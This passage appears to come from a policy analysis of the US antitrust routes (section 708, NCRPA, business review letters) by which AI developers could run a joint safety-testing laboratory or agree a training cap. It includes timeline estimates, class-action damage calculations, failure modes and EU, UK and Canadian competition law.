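Plan B would take longer. The table compares the periods in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* with the pandemic agreement's dates. The final column is an estimate that assumes Commerce works at FEMA's pace but has to write its own rules.

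| Step | Legal minimum | Pandemic agreement, 2020 | Estimate for Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's delegation to notice of first meeting | 10 days' consultation with the Attorney General and FTC before talking to companies | 46 days (27 March to 12 May) | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Rules | 30 days between publication and taking effect, normally after public comments | None needed, because FEMA had rules | 2 to 4 months |
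| Notice to first meeting | 7 days | 9 days (to 21 May) | 1 to 2 weeks |
| First meeting to approved agreement | No set period | 88 days (to 17 August) | 3 months |
| Agreement to first plan of action | No set period | 113 days (to 8 December) | 4 months |
| Total | 17 days with existing rules; 47 days with new ones, plus time for comments | 256 days | 10 to 12 months |

The legal totals assume that officials finish one step before starting the next, and that the companies agree on everything at once. They are a poor basis for planning, since FEMA took much longer even in an emergency. FEMA received 34 public comments on the agreement, and a proposal to limit AI training would probably attract many more.

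If the President made the finding on 4 January 2027 and the process moved at FEMA's pace, the plan of action would be ready on 17 September. New rules would add two to four months, so the developers could not use the cap until mid-November 2027 at the earliest, or perhaps mid-January 2028. Several new models could appear in that time. The developers should therefore ask for Plan B before any model comes close to failing the test. Until Plan B is ready, they should rely on each developer's own decision to pause.

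Once the agreement is in force, meetings need less notice. The Federal Register published the notice of FEMA's 13 October 2020 meeting five days beforehand. For a closed meeting, the sponsor can publish the notice up to ten days after the meeting, but it must always tell the Attorney General, the FTC and Congress in advance. Officials could therefore call an urgent meeting after a failed test.

### What a lawsuit could cost

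Suppose customers sue over one of the plans and win. The calculation below uses four assumptions:

- the developers have 10 million affected subscribers between them;
- each subscriber pays $20 a month;
- the harm lasts 12 months, because models could remain behind schedule after a six-month cap ends;
- the agreement makes the service worth 5% less.

The subscribers pay $2.4 billion over the year, and 5% of that is $120 million. Treble damages would be $360 million. Each subscriber would have lost only $12, so hardly anyone would sue alone, but lawyers could bring a class action on behalf of them all.

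| Legal position | Damages | Which plan it could help |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $360 million | Neither |
| NCRPA notification in force before the suit | $120 million, plus interest | Plan A, for conduct within the notification |
| Section 708 defence proven | Nothing | Plan B, or any part of Plan A that the government had approved in this way |

A successful plaintiff could also recover legal fees in the first two cases. Interest on $120 million would add about $14 million over three years at an assumed 4%. The companies would pay their own lawyers in every case, even if they won.

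The NCRPA's lower damages would not apply to any conduct under Plan A that falls outside the Act, such as an agreement on release dates that began in a laboratory meeting.

The 5% figure is the least certain assumption. If the service lost only 1% of its value, trebled damages would fall to $72 million. The calculation also leaves out businesses that pay for AI by usage, and their losses could be much larger.

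A section 708 defence saves more money than NCRPA registration only if it has more than about a two-thirds chance of succeeding. At those odds, if plaintiffs would otherwise win, the companies can expect to pay one-third of $360 million, or $120 million, which is what they would pay under the NCRPA before interest. This is another reason to register Plan A instead of putting it through section 708.

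### How the plans could fail

| Problem | Early signs in Plan A | Early signs in Plan B | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk drifts to release dates | Product managers ask to attend, or failure reports mention launch plans | Members discuss who will release first after the cap | End the discussion and have lawyers review what members learned |
| Smaller or open-weight developers are shut out | Nobody new has joined, or applicants wait months for an answer | Only the largest developers help choose the test | Publish entry criteria and let an independent person hear appeals |
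| The government withdraws approval | The Justice Department criticises its own letter | The President or the sponsor attacks the agreement in public | Suspend the affected exchanges in Plan A; stop all joint action in Plan B |
| Supervision weakens | The laboratory's lawyer starts missing meetings | Officials approve logs without asking questions | Postpone meetings until qualified people can attend |
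| A member defects | It reports only minor or old failures | Its electricity use does not match its logs | Audit the member and apply the penalty in the contract or plan |
| Foreign authorities or customers take action | A regulator asks how the laboratory handles data | A foreign competitor complains about the cap | Get advice in each major market before starting |

A government shutdown could interrupt supervision even if every official supported Plan B. The federal employee who has to attend the developers' meetings might be on unpaid leave, and the developers should not meet without a federal employee present. They could each keep to the cap in the meantime, but a plaintiff might argue that nobody was actively supervising it. Commerce should arrange in advance for essential staff to continue supervising during a shutdown.

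A President who turned against Plan B could also tell officials to end the agreement. If they did so two months into a cap, the defence would cover only those two months, and each developer would have to decide alone whether to keep waiting.

Members would be most tempted to break a cap near its end, when a secret head start would be most valuable. The plan of action should specify the penalty, such as losing a deposit, and what the other members may do in response. For example, they could be free to resume training ten days after Commerce confirmed the breach. If they negotiated a response privately, they could be acting outside the approved plan and lose the defence.

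Members of Plan A could also agree to delay or withhold safety measures. Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has warned that developers could face claims of manipulating quality if they agreed not to deploy such measures, Clubic reports. The laboratory should watch for members that wait for one another before fixing a flaw.

### Competition law outside the United States

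Section 708 and the NCRPA do not protect the developers under foreign law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Plan B would do at least two of these things. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and Mayer Brown note that the Commission can act against an information exchange without proving a formal agreement.

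The developers might reply that the US government had asked them to slow down. That argument would be stronger if the government had ordered them to, because they can refuse a voluntary agreement. American officials should therefore discuss Plan B with the Commission and other authorities before the first cap. The officials could not make the Commission accept it, but the developers would at least know whether to expect an investigation.

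Plan A should be easier to defend in Europe. The EU exempts some joint research among competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25%. Four leading developers would probably exceed that, so they would have to show that the laboratory brought technical progress, customers shared the benefit, the restrictions were necessary and plenty of competition remained. The laboratory's open membership and strict data rules would help them do so.

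The UK has a similar ban and the same maximum fine. Canadian law makes it a crime for competitors to agree to reduce the supply of a product, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. A foreign competitor such as Cohere could complain to its own regulator even if it had no case in the United States.

Foreign customers could sue too. European courts award actual losses instead of treble damages, but the developers would owe these in addition to any American award. If another 4 million subscribers in Europe each lost $12, the developers would owe them $48 million.

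### The routes compared

The table shows how each plan would fare under the main routes. None of these routes protects the companies abroad, though a binding US order would give them a better argument there.

| Route | Plan A: laboratory | Plan B: cap | Protection | Time | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary antitrust law | Probably lawful | High risk of per se condemnation | None | None | The developers |
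| Business review letter | Good fit | Approval very unlikely | Justice Department's current intention only | 60 to 90 days is the target | Justice Department |
| NCRPA registration | Covers most of the work | Excluded | Rule of reason and single damages | Up to 30 days after filing | The developers |
| 2015 cybersecurity act | Covers exchanges about cyber threats | Does not cover a cap | Exemption from federal and consistent state antitrust law | Immediate while the act is in force | The developers |
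| Section 708 | Could cover work on infrastructure and terrorism | Arguable with a narrow trigger | Complete defence if the companies prove it | Estimated 10 to 12 months | The President, sponsor, Attorney General and developers |
| Schiff–Banks bill, if enacted | Covers work on its six listed risks | Covers delays that address those risks | Defence if the companies prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose | Unknown | Congress and the President, then the developers |
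| New law requiring a pause | Not needed for testing | Covers the pause it requires | No agreement among rivals to challenge | Unknown | Congress and the President |
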